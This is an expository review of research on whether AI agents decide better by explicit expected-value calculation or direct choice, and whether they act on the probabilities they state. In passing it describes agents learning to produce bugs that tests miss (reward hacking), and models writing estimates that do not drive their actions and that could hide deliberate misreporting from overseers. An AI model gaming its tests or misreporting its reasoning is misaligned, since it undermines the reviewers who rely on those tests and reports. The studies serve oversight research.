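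A checklist can therefore help a weak decision-maker but hinder a strong one. The written details may still be useful as inputs to a formula, as the doctors' biopsy ratings were in the study of Hodgkin's disease. So a company could let a skilled agent choose in its usual way and have a second copy record the details. The record would not interfere with the choice, but it would not explain it either.

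Verbal overshadowing may not affect AI agents. A witness has to remember a face while writing about it, whereas a language model can still refer to the original log file after it has written an estimate. Only experiments on models can settle whether writing an estimate improves or worsens their judgment.

### Distraction and simple rules

*A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) combined experiments on medical diagnosis and found no significant benefit from distracting people before they decide. The experiments test a claim by some psychologists that a few minutes of distraction improves complex decisions, because unconscious thought can weigh many factors at once. All participants see the same cases, but some think about them before making a diagnosis while others spend the time on a task such as solving anagrams. So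 even if too much analysis can spoil a judgment, fast recognition by a trained nurse has much better support than the idea that a novice should avoid thinking.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a different case against full calculation. As Larrick and Feiler summarise it, ordinary thinking is well adapted to handling limited information quickly and accurately. It often relies on what he calls fast and frugal heuristics, short rules that use one or a few cues and ignore the rest. When data are scarce, a full calculation, like Dawes's fitted weights, has more numbers to get wrong than a short rule does. The bankruptcy study, in which a single financial ratio did better than most loan officers, fits this argument.

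The fix-or-ask example shows how this can happen. Suppose a company has records of 20 similar fixes, and the true success rate is 95%. There is a 36% chance that all 20 worked (0.95²⁰). An agent that treated the observed rate as the true rate would then assume 100% success and apply the next fix without asking, which loses 90 minutes on average. Over many such cases, relying on the calculation would lose about 32 minutes per fix. Always asking would lose nothing here, and even if fixes never failed, it would waste only ten minutes each time.

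A more careful calculation avoids this mistake. One standard correction adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the record, which turns 20 out of 20 into 21 out of 22, or about 95%. That is below the 99.5% threshold, so the agent asks. It would need more than 198 successes in a row for the corrected figure to pass. With so little data, the corrected calculation and the simple rule lead to the same decision, and the rule is easier to check. With several thousand records, the calculation becomes more useful because it can show which kinds of fix are safe to apply without asking.

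### Which agents could have good intuition

Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, so applying their conditions to AI agents is an inference. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, resembles practice with feedback, so it should produce reliable tacit judgment where the work is regular and training scores the outcome quickly and correctly.

In much of programming, an agent could plausibly learn to judge well without calculating, because it can attempt thousands of repairs during training and automatic tests can score each one within minutes. It may learn to recognise a bad fix from cues that neither it nor its developer could list, as the nurses did with infections. Requiring a written estimate before every edit would then add little, and could make the agent's choices worse if agents are like dermatologists.

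The quality of this intuition would depend on the tests. If they miss a type of bug, training rewards fixes that contain it, and the agent gets better at producing them. The agent would see its judgment confirmed every time, as did the doctor who spread typhoid.

Rare harms are harder to learn about from practice. Suppose an agent practises on 10,000 repairs. If one repair in 1,000 corrupts the backups, the agent will see about ten examples. If the rate is one in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that it will see none. The practice environment may not contain backups, or the scoring may not count damage to them.

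Delay causes a similar problem. An agent may earn a reward for a code change that passes every test but leaves a security hole, which leads to a break-in six months later. Training that ended with the test results could not have taught the agent to avoid that mistake. Lost customers and harm to people outside the company are also hard to score automatically.

A single agent could therefore be excellent at judging whether a fix will pass its tests but poor at judging whether to apply it to a live system. A developer could not detect this difference from the agent's success rate on ordinary repairs or from its confidence. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a situation is new as a mark of real expertise, so a developer could test for this ability by adding unfamiliar hazards to routine work and counting how often the agent stops.

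Writing down a probability does not make up for missing experience. An agent that has never seen a backup destroyed has no better basis for stating "one in 1,000" than for feeling that the repair is safe. But a written estimate can be based on data the agent could not have learned from its own practice, such as the rate of lost backups across all of the company's servers.

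## Models that calculate against models that choose directly

Researchers can test the same AI model in two ways. They can let the model choose an action directly, or let a calculation choose one from the model's estimates. They have compared these methods on board games, customer support, stock ordering and exam questions, and the better method depends on the task.

### Search in Go and chess

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is an early example. For any position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program can immediately play the move with the highest probability, or it can use both outputs to guide a search through many possible continuations. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rates both versions on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between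 two players' ratings. The network alone reached 3,055, and the same network with search reached 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

Later chess networks play very well without searching. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network on ten million games in which Stockfish, a chess engine that does search, had valued the legal moves. The network scores each move once and plays the best. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. But it had learned from billions of values that Stockfish's search produced, so the calculation took place before the game instead of during it. A developer could likewise train an agent on decisions that a careful calculation recommends, then let it act without calculating.

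Games suit calculation unusually well because the rules specify exactly what each move does and what a win is worth, whereas an agent repairing a server has to estimate the effects of its actions and the value of the result.

### An early test with language models

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeLLMa*, had GPT-4, a model from 2023, choose which fruit a farmer should plant or which share an investor should buy. Their method has three steps:

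1. The model lists unknown factors, such as drought, with a few possible values for each. It rates each value from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and software converts the ratings into probabilities.
2. The software draws possible futures from these probabilities and pairs them with the available actions. The model ranks small batches of the pairs by how well they serve the user's goal, and a statistical formula turns the rankings into utilities.
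3. Ordinary code averages the utilities for each action and picks the highest.

The method found the best fruit in 73% of problems and the best stock in 64%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that received only the question and the background data, scored 33% and 35%. Liu and colleagues also tried a prompt close to a requirement to state estimates, in which GPT-4 listed the unknown factors, rated how likely they were and then made its own decision, but this did much worse than the full method. When there were many options, the simpler prompts often did worse than random guessing, partly because the model's answers followed the tone of the report it had read.

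The evidence is weaker than it looks because the 120 fruit problems are all the combinations of the same seven fruits in one year, so one lucky judgment about avocados could improve dozens of answers. GPT-4's probability forecasts also added little to its accuracy. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with equal probabilities in a cheaper version of the method, accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%. The same change lowered Claude 3's accuracy from 40.8% to 32.5%. Much of GPT-4's gain therefore seems to have come from comparing concrete futures rather than from forecasting which would happen.

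### Solving an agent's recurring decisions

The most detailed comparison with current models is in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, October 2026). Vatsa and Eiers observe that an agent doing routine work repeatedly faces the same few decisions, even though the wording of each conversation is new, so they solve those decisions once and reuse the answers.

Simple rules first reduce each past conversation to a state, the few facts that the next move depends on. A program counts how often each outcome followed, somebody sets the cost of each move, and a standard algorithm finds the moves with the lowest expected cost. A controller, a short program around the model, then makes those moves. It passes a turn to the model only when the state doesn't determine what to send. Vatsa and Eiers call the combination a Bellman language model, after the mathematician Richard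 Bellman. It is a form of external calculation, but most of its probabilities come from records rather than from the agent.

Suppose a customer cannot send picture messages. In eight past cases, roaming was off in six, airplane mode was on in four and the network setting was wrong in four. Each of the first two checks takes one message from the customer, and the third takes two. The chance of finding a fault per message is therefore 0.75 for roaming, 0.5 for airplane mode and 0.25 for the network setting. Checking in that order would have taken 21 messages over the eight cases, while the other five orders would have taken 22 to 30.

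A model might choose badly because its probabilities are wrong or because it makes poor use of them. To separate the two, Vatsa and Eiers built a simulated coding task in which they knew the true probabilities and could work out the exact cost of any way of deciding:

| Who chose the moves | Average cost per task (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Solver using the true probabilities | 29.9 |
| Solver using Claude Opus 5.5's estimates | 29.9 |
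| Claude Opus 5, after reasoning | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, by quick judgment | 33.0 |

The solver did as well with the model's estimates as with the true probabilities, so the extra two to three minutes came from how the models chose. Their choices added 8% to 10% to the time, even though they matched the solver's move in only 54% to 59% of states, so many of the disagreements must have added little time. Using probabilities carelessly can also be far worse than not calculating. A program that treated the most likely situation as certain got stuck repeating itself and took 239 minutes per task.

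The setup of this experiment favoured calculation because Claude wrote the simulated world, including its probabilities, and the list of states contained everything the solver needed. The reasoned choices also came from an older model than the estimates did, so the measured gap between the two may be too large.

### Telling a model the answer or acting on it

The main test used a simulated phone company from a public benchmark. A language model plays a customer whose phone has one or more faults, and the agent has to find and fix all of them. Vatsa and Eiers ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 114 cases, with and without the controller. They also gave Qwen the solved order of checks and the steps of each procedure as written instructions:

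| Agent | Cases solved (of 114) | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen alone, with reasoning switched on | 62 | 18.7 |
| Qwen with written instructions | 69 | 23.1 |
| Qwen with written instructions and reasoning | 103 | 19.5 |
| Controller alone, with no model | 90 | 0 |
| Controller with Qwen | 102 | 4.9 |
| Controller with Qwen, with reasoning switched on | 112 | 0.8 |
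| Opus alone | 111 | 17.0 |
| Controller with Opus | 113 | 0.6 |

Written instructions more than doubled the number of cases that Qwen solved without reasoning. When Qwen could reason in both set-ups, the controller still solved more cases, 112 to 103. It also needed far fewer model calls, which saves money. With a later version, a conversation with Opus cost about one cent instead of 49. At that rate, a controller that costs $1,000 to build recovers its cost after about 2,100 conversations.

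The expected-cost calculation optimised the order of the checks, but the order hardly mattered. The controller and Qwen fixed 102 cases with the calculated order, 103 with the order in the company's troubleshooting guide and 97 with a random order. Qwen's usual mistake was to hand the customer to a human while there were still checks to make, which it did in 76 of its 83 failures. The controller succeeded because it never skipped a check or stopped early, and a checklist enforced by the software could have done the same. An earlier controller that mainly blocked premature hand-offs raised Qwen's success rate by 20 points on another set of cases, but it was no better than a simpler rule from the company's written policy.

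An agent may also ignore a recommendation, so showing it the result of a calculation differs in practice from binding it to that result. When an early controller suggested that a coding agent stop work, the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions.

### Ordering stock and sorting test failures

Calculation improved decisions most clearly in stock ordering. In this benchmark, an agent decides how much to buy each period without knowing future demand or, in some cases, when deliveries will arrive. The score is based on profit on sales minus the cost of holding stock. The solver, which uses no language model, scored 0.625, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. On 60 randomly chosen problems, the solver scored 0.598 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.560, even though Claude was given a standard formula's recommendation before each order.

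Here Vatsa and Eiers could separate the value of good estimates from the value of a good decision rule. The standard formula alone scored 0.445. With the solver's estimates of demand and delivery times, it scored 0.531. Then replacing the formula with the solver's rule raised the score to between 0.611 and 0.625, depending on the version. The estimates and the rule each accounted for about half of the gain.

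The third test used records from Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser. When an automatic test fails, either the latest code change has broken something or the test is unreliable and failed by chance. The agent can run the test again or have a language model read the error log. It must finally ignore the failure, undo the change or ask a person. Ignoring a real fault costs two hours of a developer's time, undoing a good change costs one hour, and asking a person costs 15 minutes. If b is the probability of a real fault, the expected costs in hours are:

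- **Ignore:** 2b
- **Undo:** 1 − b
- **Ask:** 0.25

Ignoring is best when b is below 12.5%, asking is best between 12.5% and 75%, and undoing is best above 75%. An agent that estimates b at 30% when it is actually 50% still makes the right choice, but one that estimates 80% when it is actually 70% undoes a change it should have asked about.

The controller made this second kind of mistake. In the 71 failures where it was most confident of a real fault, it was right 51 times, or 72%. Undoing those changes took about 17 minutes on average, while asking would have taken 15. Using older cases to calibrate the weight the controller gave each piece of evidence cut its average cost from $16.18 to $14.16 per failure.

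Even after that correction, the calculation did not beat the one-line rule of rerunning the test once and then asking a person. The rule cost $13.23 per failure, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Qwen also cost $13.23 per failure when it received the controller's prices and probabilities and chose for itself. In a separate sample, Qwen started by rerunning the test, which is the rule's first step, in 612 of 631 cases.

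These figures come from only 169 failures, which Mozilla had already chosen to rerun at least twice. On a larger set, with simulated results for the missing reruns, the controllers looked cheaper than the rule, but Vatsa and Eiers do not count this as evidence. The uncalibrated version was the most expensive of their four planning controllers on real results but the cheapest in a simulator built on the same assumptions. A company that tests an expected-value calculation against its own estimates could be misled in the same way.

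### When most of the work is writing

The last test was fixing bugs in SymPy, a mathematics program. The agent spends most of its time there reading and writing code, and the state settled only 15% to 22% of its turns, compared with 98% of Opus's turns in phone support. The best controller succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts and the agent alone in 14, a difference that could be due to chance. A rule that stopped the agent at its first passing test also succeeded in 19. The controllers did reduce the amount of text the model had to process. Before building anything, a company can use old logs to count how many of the agent's turns a simple controller could have settled.

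Vatsa and Eiers acknowledge several limits. Their strongest evidence comes from a single benchmark with 19 types of fault, and its simulated customers may vary less than real ones. Outside phone support, they separated test data from development less strictly. Their controllers did not improve results on two retail benchmarks. A solver can also choose only from the moves it is given, so an agent still needs its model to generate new ones.

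### Choosing between gambles

If a problem already states the odds and payoffs, a model only has to combine them. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between pairs of gambles, with options such as a 70% chance of $100. They compared the answers with the choices that would maximise expected money.

The models fell into two groups. Among the leading commercial models, those trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made choices that had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value maximiser's. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1, whose answers often changed when the two gambles swapped places or when the problem described losses instead of gains. People had a correlation of only 0.14, probably because they tend to depart from expected value on gambles of this kind. Comparisons between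 open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning suggest that this training accounts for much of the difference between the two groups.

Asking for a written justification had mixed effects. A one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the maximiser, but a request for mathematical reasoning often moved conversational models back. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed, so a rule requiring them to show their working would have changed few of their choices. Ge and colleagues did not distinguish explanations given before a choice from those given after it, and the study used only three basic pairs of gambles.

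In a second version, the models saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated odds. This is closer to an agent's work, since logs record outcomes rather than their probabilities. Every leading commercial model's choices became less like those of an expected-value maximiser. The change was moderate for the reasoning models among them, but large for conversational models and most open reasoning models. A program that counts the past results and gives the model their frequencies would remove this source of error.

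### Answering or refusing

Most decisions also require the agent to estimate its own chance of being right. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested this using multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses eight and a refusal scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 8/9, or about 89%.

The models, which date from 2024 and January 2025, seldom calculated the expected value of answering. In a sample of 100 responses to hard science questions, only four did, all correctly. In one of the others, the model put its confidence at 95% but concluded that the penalty outweighed the reward, although answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40 = +0.55 points. When the same models had to decide whether to open one of four boxes, with no question to answer, 95 of 100 responses used expected value. The models could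 do the calculation but rarely did it when they also had a science problem to solve.

The study then compared ways of prompting the models to calculate. One prompt asked for an answer, a confidence figure and a decision in a single response, much as a written requirement would. Another method used three separate calls, passing the answer and then the confidence figure to the next call. The scores below are averages for six models when a wrong answer cost eight points:

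| Method | Graduate science | Medical exams | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes not mentioned, no option to refuse | −3.66 | −0.62 | −0.41 |
| Stakes stated | −3.47 | −0.57 | −0.36 |
| Three steps in one response | −3.43 | −0.60 | −0.39 |
| Three separate calls | −1.31 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Refusing every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking for all the steps in one response made almost no difference. Using a separate call for each step helped a great deal, and it also helped two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. This may be partly because a model judges its answer more realistically when it cannot see the argument that led to it. Hiding the earlier reasoning from the call that estimated confidence improved the final score in 10 of 12 comparisons. A model that writes everything at once may also fail to use the figure it has just written. Researchers can check this by editing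 the figure and seeing whether the decision changes.

Even with separate calls, the average model outscored one that refused everything only on general knowledge, and only slightly. The calculation could not make up for overconfident estimates. When a right answer earned eight points and a wrong answer lost one, even a random guess was worth making, and separate calls lowered scores slightly because the models sometimes refused. A company that knows all its stakes are low would do better to let the agent act.

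### When reasoning lowers accuracy

Written reasoning can also make a model's answers worse. An early demonstration, *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), tested models on tasks that people do worse when they think in words, including recognising faces, where psychologists call the effect verbal overshadowing. In another task, a model studies strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judges whether new strings follow them. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, scored up to 36 points lower on this task than GPT-4o answering directly. But on three other tasks that people do worse when they think, reasoning left the models' results unchanged or improved them, so human weaknesses don't reliably predict where reasoning will hurt a model.

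Tests published in 2026 still find cases where more reasoning makes models less accurate, though the evidence for some is weak. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. On the hardest of three benchmarks, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3 from lowest to highest cut its accuracy from 84% to 69%. On the other two, effort made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on the hardest benchmark clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues generally limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which is roughly the same length, so some of these mistakes may be answers cut off by the limit.

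*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested newer models on questions that people find trivial, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an office across the street. Extended reasoning raised overall accuracy by about three points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It helped most on questions about what people mean in social situations, but it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on everyday physics by 27 points and Opus's accuracy on questions with misleading wording by 20. Each category has only five questions, so a single question can account for a 20-point drop.

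Models are less reliable at long procedures that must be exact. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave models puzzles that require a precise sequence of moves, where one mistake ruins the result. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten moves and 34% of those that needed 30. Errors compound, so a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 30 steps only 55% of the time. Guo and colleagues argue that the error rate per step also rises as the text gets longer. On one set of puzzles, twelve models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning in words and 76% to 94% when they could use a tool. A model can write out an expected-value sum with three outcomes, but it should use a program to track how 30 commands would change a set of files.

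Comparisons with direct answers can also hide the benefits of reasoning, because many models work through a problem even when told to give only the answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. On competition mathematics, reasoning step by step seemed to add 2.7 points for Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model. The gain was 16 points when they prevented the model from reasoning before its direct answer, by starting that answer for it and cutting it off after a few words. An agent that appears to choose directly may likewise have done some of the calculation in its text.

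### Which decisions to calculate

An agent gains most from calculation when it faces the same choice many times, somebody can list the options and assign values to the outcomes, and records show how often each outcome occurs. Stock ordering meets all these conditions, which resemble those under which Meehl and his successors found that formulas predict at least as well as experts. The benefit also depends on having a separate program combine the numbers, since asking a model to write the steps and then decide for itself helped little with either the fruit problems or the exam questions.

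Direct choice is the better default when the work is mainly writing, when the agent has to recognise something that nobody has turned into a list of cues, or when mistakes do little harm. Where one option is nearly always best, as in Mozilla's test failures, a short rule can match the calculation with less work. The case for requiring estimates in simple one-off gambles with known odds is weaker than it once was, because recent reasoning models mostly choose the option with the higher expected value anyway.

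Many tasks contain decisions of both kinds. In the fix-or-ask example, the agent should find the fault and write the repair in its usual way. A program could then decide whether to apply the repair or ask a person, because that choice recurs with every fix.

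## Whether agents act on the numbers they state

A written estimate explains an agent's action only if a different estimate would have led to a different action. An agent might state a 95% chance that a fix works and then act as if the fix were certain to work. Researchers check whether agents act on their estimates by comparing stated numbers with choices across many cases, editing the written record to see whether the decision changes, and interrupting an agent's reasoning to find out when it settles on an action. Recent models do fairly well on self-contained questions, but the evidence is more worrying for agents in the middle of long tasks.

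### Information that the number leaves out

Suppose an agent gives each of 200 fixes a 90% chance of working, and 180 of them work. It applies 100 and asks a person about the other 100. If 90 fixes work in each group, knowing which ones the agent chose to apply doesn't help predict which ones work. But if 98 of the applied fixes work and only 82 of the others do, the agent could tell safer fixes from riskier ones and left that knowledge out of its estimates.

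Yamin, Tang and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If p is the stated probability, a is the action and y is what turns out to be true, the number is a sufficient summary of what the agent knows when:

P(y | p, a) = P(y | p)

If an agent acts on the probability it states, its action should not help you predict the outcome once you know that probability. The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate. An agent that writes 90% whenever the true chance is 60% still passes this test if its actions give no further information about the outcome. The tester also doesn't need to know how the agent values the outcomes.

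An agent that wrote random numbers and acted at random would pass this test too, because its actions would reveal nothing. Yamin, Tang and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity test, which checks that choices shift steadily in one direction as the stated probability rises. With two actions, the agent must not become less likely to act as its stated probability goes up. With three or more, this sum must not fall as p rises:

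q₁(p)d₁ + q₂(p)d₂ + … + qₙ(p)dₙ

Here q₁(p) is how often the agent takes the first action when it states p, and d₁ is how much better that action is when the condition is present than when it is absent. The tester doesn't know the d values, so a program searches for any set that makes the sum rise. Suppose an agent can rule out a disease (d = 0), defer to a doctor (d = 0.5) or diagnose the disease (d = 1):

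| Stated chance of disease | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.95 |

Deferral becomes more common and then less common, but the sum rises throughout, so the agent passes.

An agent that passes both tests behaves exactly like some nearly rational agent that believes its own stated numbers. Nearly rational agents here include those that choose with some randomness, plan for the worst case or lean towards a default. The proof requires that an action's value depend only on the action and the true condition, not on the individual patient. Without that limit, any behaviour would fit some set of values, which is the problem Bales found in the coherence argument.

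The medical experiments covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases for each. The models gave a probability in one conversation and chose an action in another. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, so the actions always carried some information that the numbers had left out. To measure how much, the researchers predicted who had the condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how far the second method reduced the squared error:

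| Model | Average over four tasks | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% |

In the example of the 200 fixes, knowing the action reduces the squared error by 7%, from 0.0900 to 0.0836. The gaps for the stronger models are therefore small on average, but they were much larger for heart disease. Correcting the probabilities for overconfidence did not close the gaps, because it gives every case rated at 90% the same new figure.

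The monotonicity results were better. Choices rose clearly with the stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations, and six more were consistent with a flat or rising pattern. Choices clearly fell as the stated probability rose only for Llama 4 Scout on the fever cases.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* warns that these tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. The tests are also weak evidence of coherence, since the models that did best on them did not necessarily give probabilities that were consistent with each other. Each model chose its action in a conversation that did not contain its estimate, so the experiments show whether it holds a stable view of a case, but not whether writing an estimate first would change what it does.

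### One belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked more broadly whether a single number can describe how a model responds to many different requests about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

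Each case had 16 prompts, three for the probability of the event and 13 for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts were in sets of three that should get the same answer. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease was at least 10%. The second said that missing the disease was nine times as bad as an unnecessary screening. The third offered a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. The threshold is 10% in all three.

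Smolin and Wilder then inferred a degree of belief for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Inferring two numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their stated probabilities were a poorer guide to their decisions.

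This is good evidence that a capable model's stated number is related to its choices. But a model's numbers can rank cases correctly even if it switches from one action to another at the wrong point. Smolin and Wilder estimated the belief at which each model was equally likely to act or not, and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the prompt's threshold, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. The thresholds of the last two also depended on the wording. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't worded as a bet.

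Such a mismatch can turn a good estimate into a bad decision. Suppose the instructions imply a threshold of 10%, but the model screens only patients above 20%. It would then decline to screen a patient whose risk it correctly estimates at 15%. If an unnecessary screening counts as a loss of one unit and a missed disease as a loss of nine, declining has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, compared with 0.85 for screening. A reviewer who looked only at the probability would not notice the mistake. The study tested thresholds only from 5% to 33%, so it doesn't show how well models follow one as high as 99.5%.

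A model's estimate for a case can also change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probabilities also tended to predict decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. A company that asks a fresh copy of an agent for the estimate may therefore get a different number from the one behind the action.

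### Inferring the numbers from the choices

Even if one belief predicts so much behaviour, a company would find it difficult to work out an agent's numbers from its actions instead of requiring a written estimate. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) shows why. Suppose one agent thinks a fix has a 99% chance of working and counts a failure as a loss of 2,000 minutes, so it must be 99.5% confident to act without asking. Another thinks the chance is 90% and counts a failure as a loss of 200 minutes, so its threshold is 95%. Both ask a person, and the company cannot tell from this choice alone that their beliefs and values differ.

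Helzner measures how closely choices conform to expected utility with this formula:

P(option i) = e^(αUᵢ) / (e^(αU₁) + … + e^(αUₙ))

Uᵢ is the expected utility of option i given the agent's own beliefs and values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is the agent's sensitivity to differences in expected utility. With α at 0, the agent chooses at random. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, an agent picks the better one 73% of the time with an α of 10 and more than 99% of the time with an α of 50. The value of α therefore measures how closely the agent's choices follow its expected utilities, instead of classifying the agent as rational or irrational.

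In simulations, Helzner could estimate α precisely from an agent's choices, but the beliefs and utilities stayed almost undetermined because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Adding gambles with known odds should separate them in principle, but with realistic amounts of data it narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%. Smolin and Wilder could recover beliefs because their prompts stated many of the thresholds and also asked for probabilities directly. These results are an argument for a written estimate, because without one a reviewer can learn whether an agent's choices are consistent but not which beliefs and utilities produced them.

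Helzner also used the method to test whether α changed with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The tests covered two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tasks, insurance claims and bets on balls drawn from urns. The method detected a pattern in two of the four combinations of model and task.

The values in an estimate raise the same question as the probabilities. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models assign a lottery a utility closer to the expected utility of its prizes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), one ranking of outcomes per topic predicted 94% of seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes that weren't used to build the ranking. These are choices between written descriptions, though, and an agent that ranks outcomes consistently in a questionnaire may not pursue them consistently in its work.

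### Editing the record

An agent that has already decided what to do can write a number to match, so agreement between the record and the action doesn't prove that one produced the other. A stronger test is to change the recorded number and check whether the decision changes too. For the software fix, a tester could replace the agent's 99.7% with 95%, leave everything else alone and see whether the agent now asks a person.

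Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran tests like this on 12 open-weight models. They chose tasks in which a completed record settles the decision exactly. In one, a model marks each item of a chemistry rubric as true or false, and the items add up to a grade. An expected-value record has the same property, because its probabilities and values determine which action comes out best. Somov and colleagues first checked whether each decision matched the model's own record. They then corrected a wrong record, or put an error into a right one, and asked the model to decide again. These are the results for two of the largest models:

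| Task and record | Llama 3.1 70B: matches before the edit | Matches before and after | Qwen3 235B: matches before the edit | Matches before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers with a rubric | 70% | 64% | 83% | 70% |
| Checking claims with yes-or-no questions | 81% | 59% | 45% | 10% |
| Checking statements with a table query | 47% | 35% | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting a program's output from a list of its steps | 60% | 43% | 74% | 16% |

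The share of consistent decisions fell by an average of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks once the models also had to follow the edit. The drop was smaller for the table queries, where the models had often contradicted their own records from the start.

A model could often ignore the record because it could reach the answer without it. On the fact-checking task, models were right 82% of the time on average without a checklist. On the programming task, a capable model can work out the answer from the program without looking at its written steps, which probably explains why some of the larger Qwen models followed the edited steps least. But the strongest models followed edits fairly well in chemistry grading, where the grade depends on adding up the rubric. An agent that can recognise the right action without calculating may likewise state an expected-value estimate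 without using it to decide.

If someone edits a step in the record so that it contradicts the program, a model can sensibly ignore the edit, because trusting the program gives the true output. Somov and colleagues therefore told two models that the record might have been changed from outside and should take priority over everything else. The effect was small and unpredictable. For Qwen3 8B, the instruction raised the share of chemistry decisions that matched before and after from 52% to 63%, but lowered the share on fact-checking from 31% to 21%. Models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one, the opposite of what a supervisor would want.

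Training the models to prefer answers that followed the edited record worked better than instructions, but not on every task. It raised Qwen3 8B's chemistry result to 73%. On fact-checking, the same training increased the model's accuracy from 63% to 92% but left its response to edits almost unchanged, at 29%. A developer who sees an agent's decisions improve therefore can't assume that the agent now relies more on its record.

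The problem largely disappeared when the model passed its record to a program that computed the decision. For most of the models tested this way, the drop after an edit shrank to less than three points. On fact-checking, the drop had been as large as 63 points, but with the program it was at most three for every model. The program prevents arithmetic mistakes and stops the model from bypassing its record and answering directly from the original problem. Some of the smallest models still failed, partly because they had trouble copying the rubric into the request.

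The models in these experiments were released in 2024 and 2025, and Somov and colleagues turned off reasoning mode in those that had it. A current model that reasons before it answers might use its record more faithfully. None of the records contained probabilities, so a useful next experiment would be the direct test of editing a stated probability, such as 99.7%, and observing what the agent does.

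### When the agent settles on an action

Where an estimate appears in the reasoning could matter as much as its content. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, followed an agent's decisions as they formed. The agent, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, saw a text map of a nine-by-nine grid before each move and had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal.

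The researchers did not rely on what the model wrote about its position. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's belief from its activations, the numbers that its neural network computes internally. They inferred how much the model valued each position from the moves it usually made. The belief-action gap is then:

gap = highest expected value of any action − expected value of the action taken

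Both terms use the agent's own belief, so the gap is zero if the agent takes the best action given that belief, even when the belief is wrong. In the fix-or-ask example, an agent that believes the fix has a 95% chance of working but applies it has a gap of 47 − (−43), or 90 minutes.

Reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs. Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its beliefs did not become more precise, since the classifiers identified the agent's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards.

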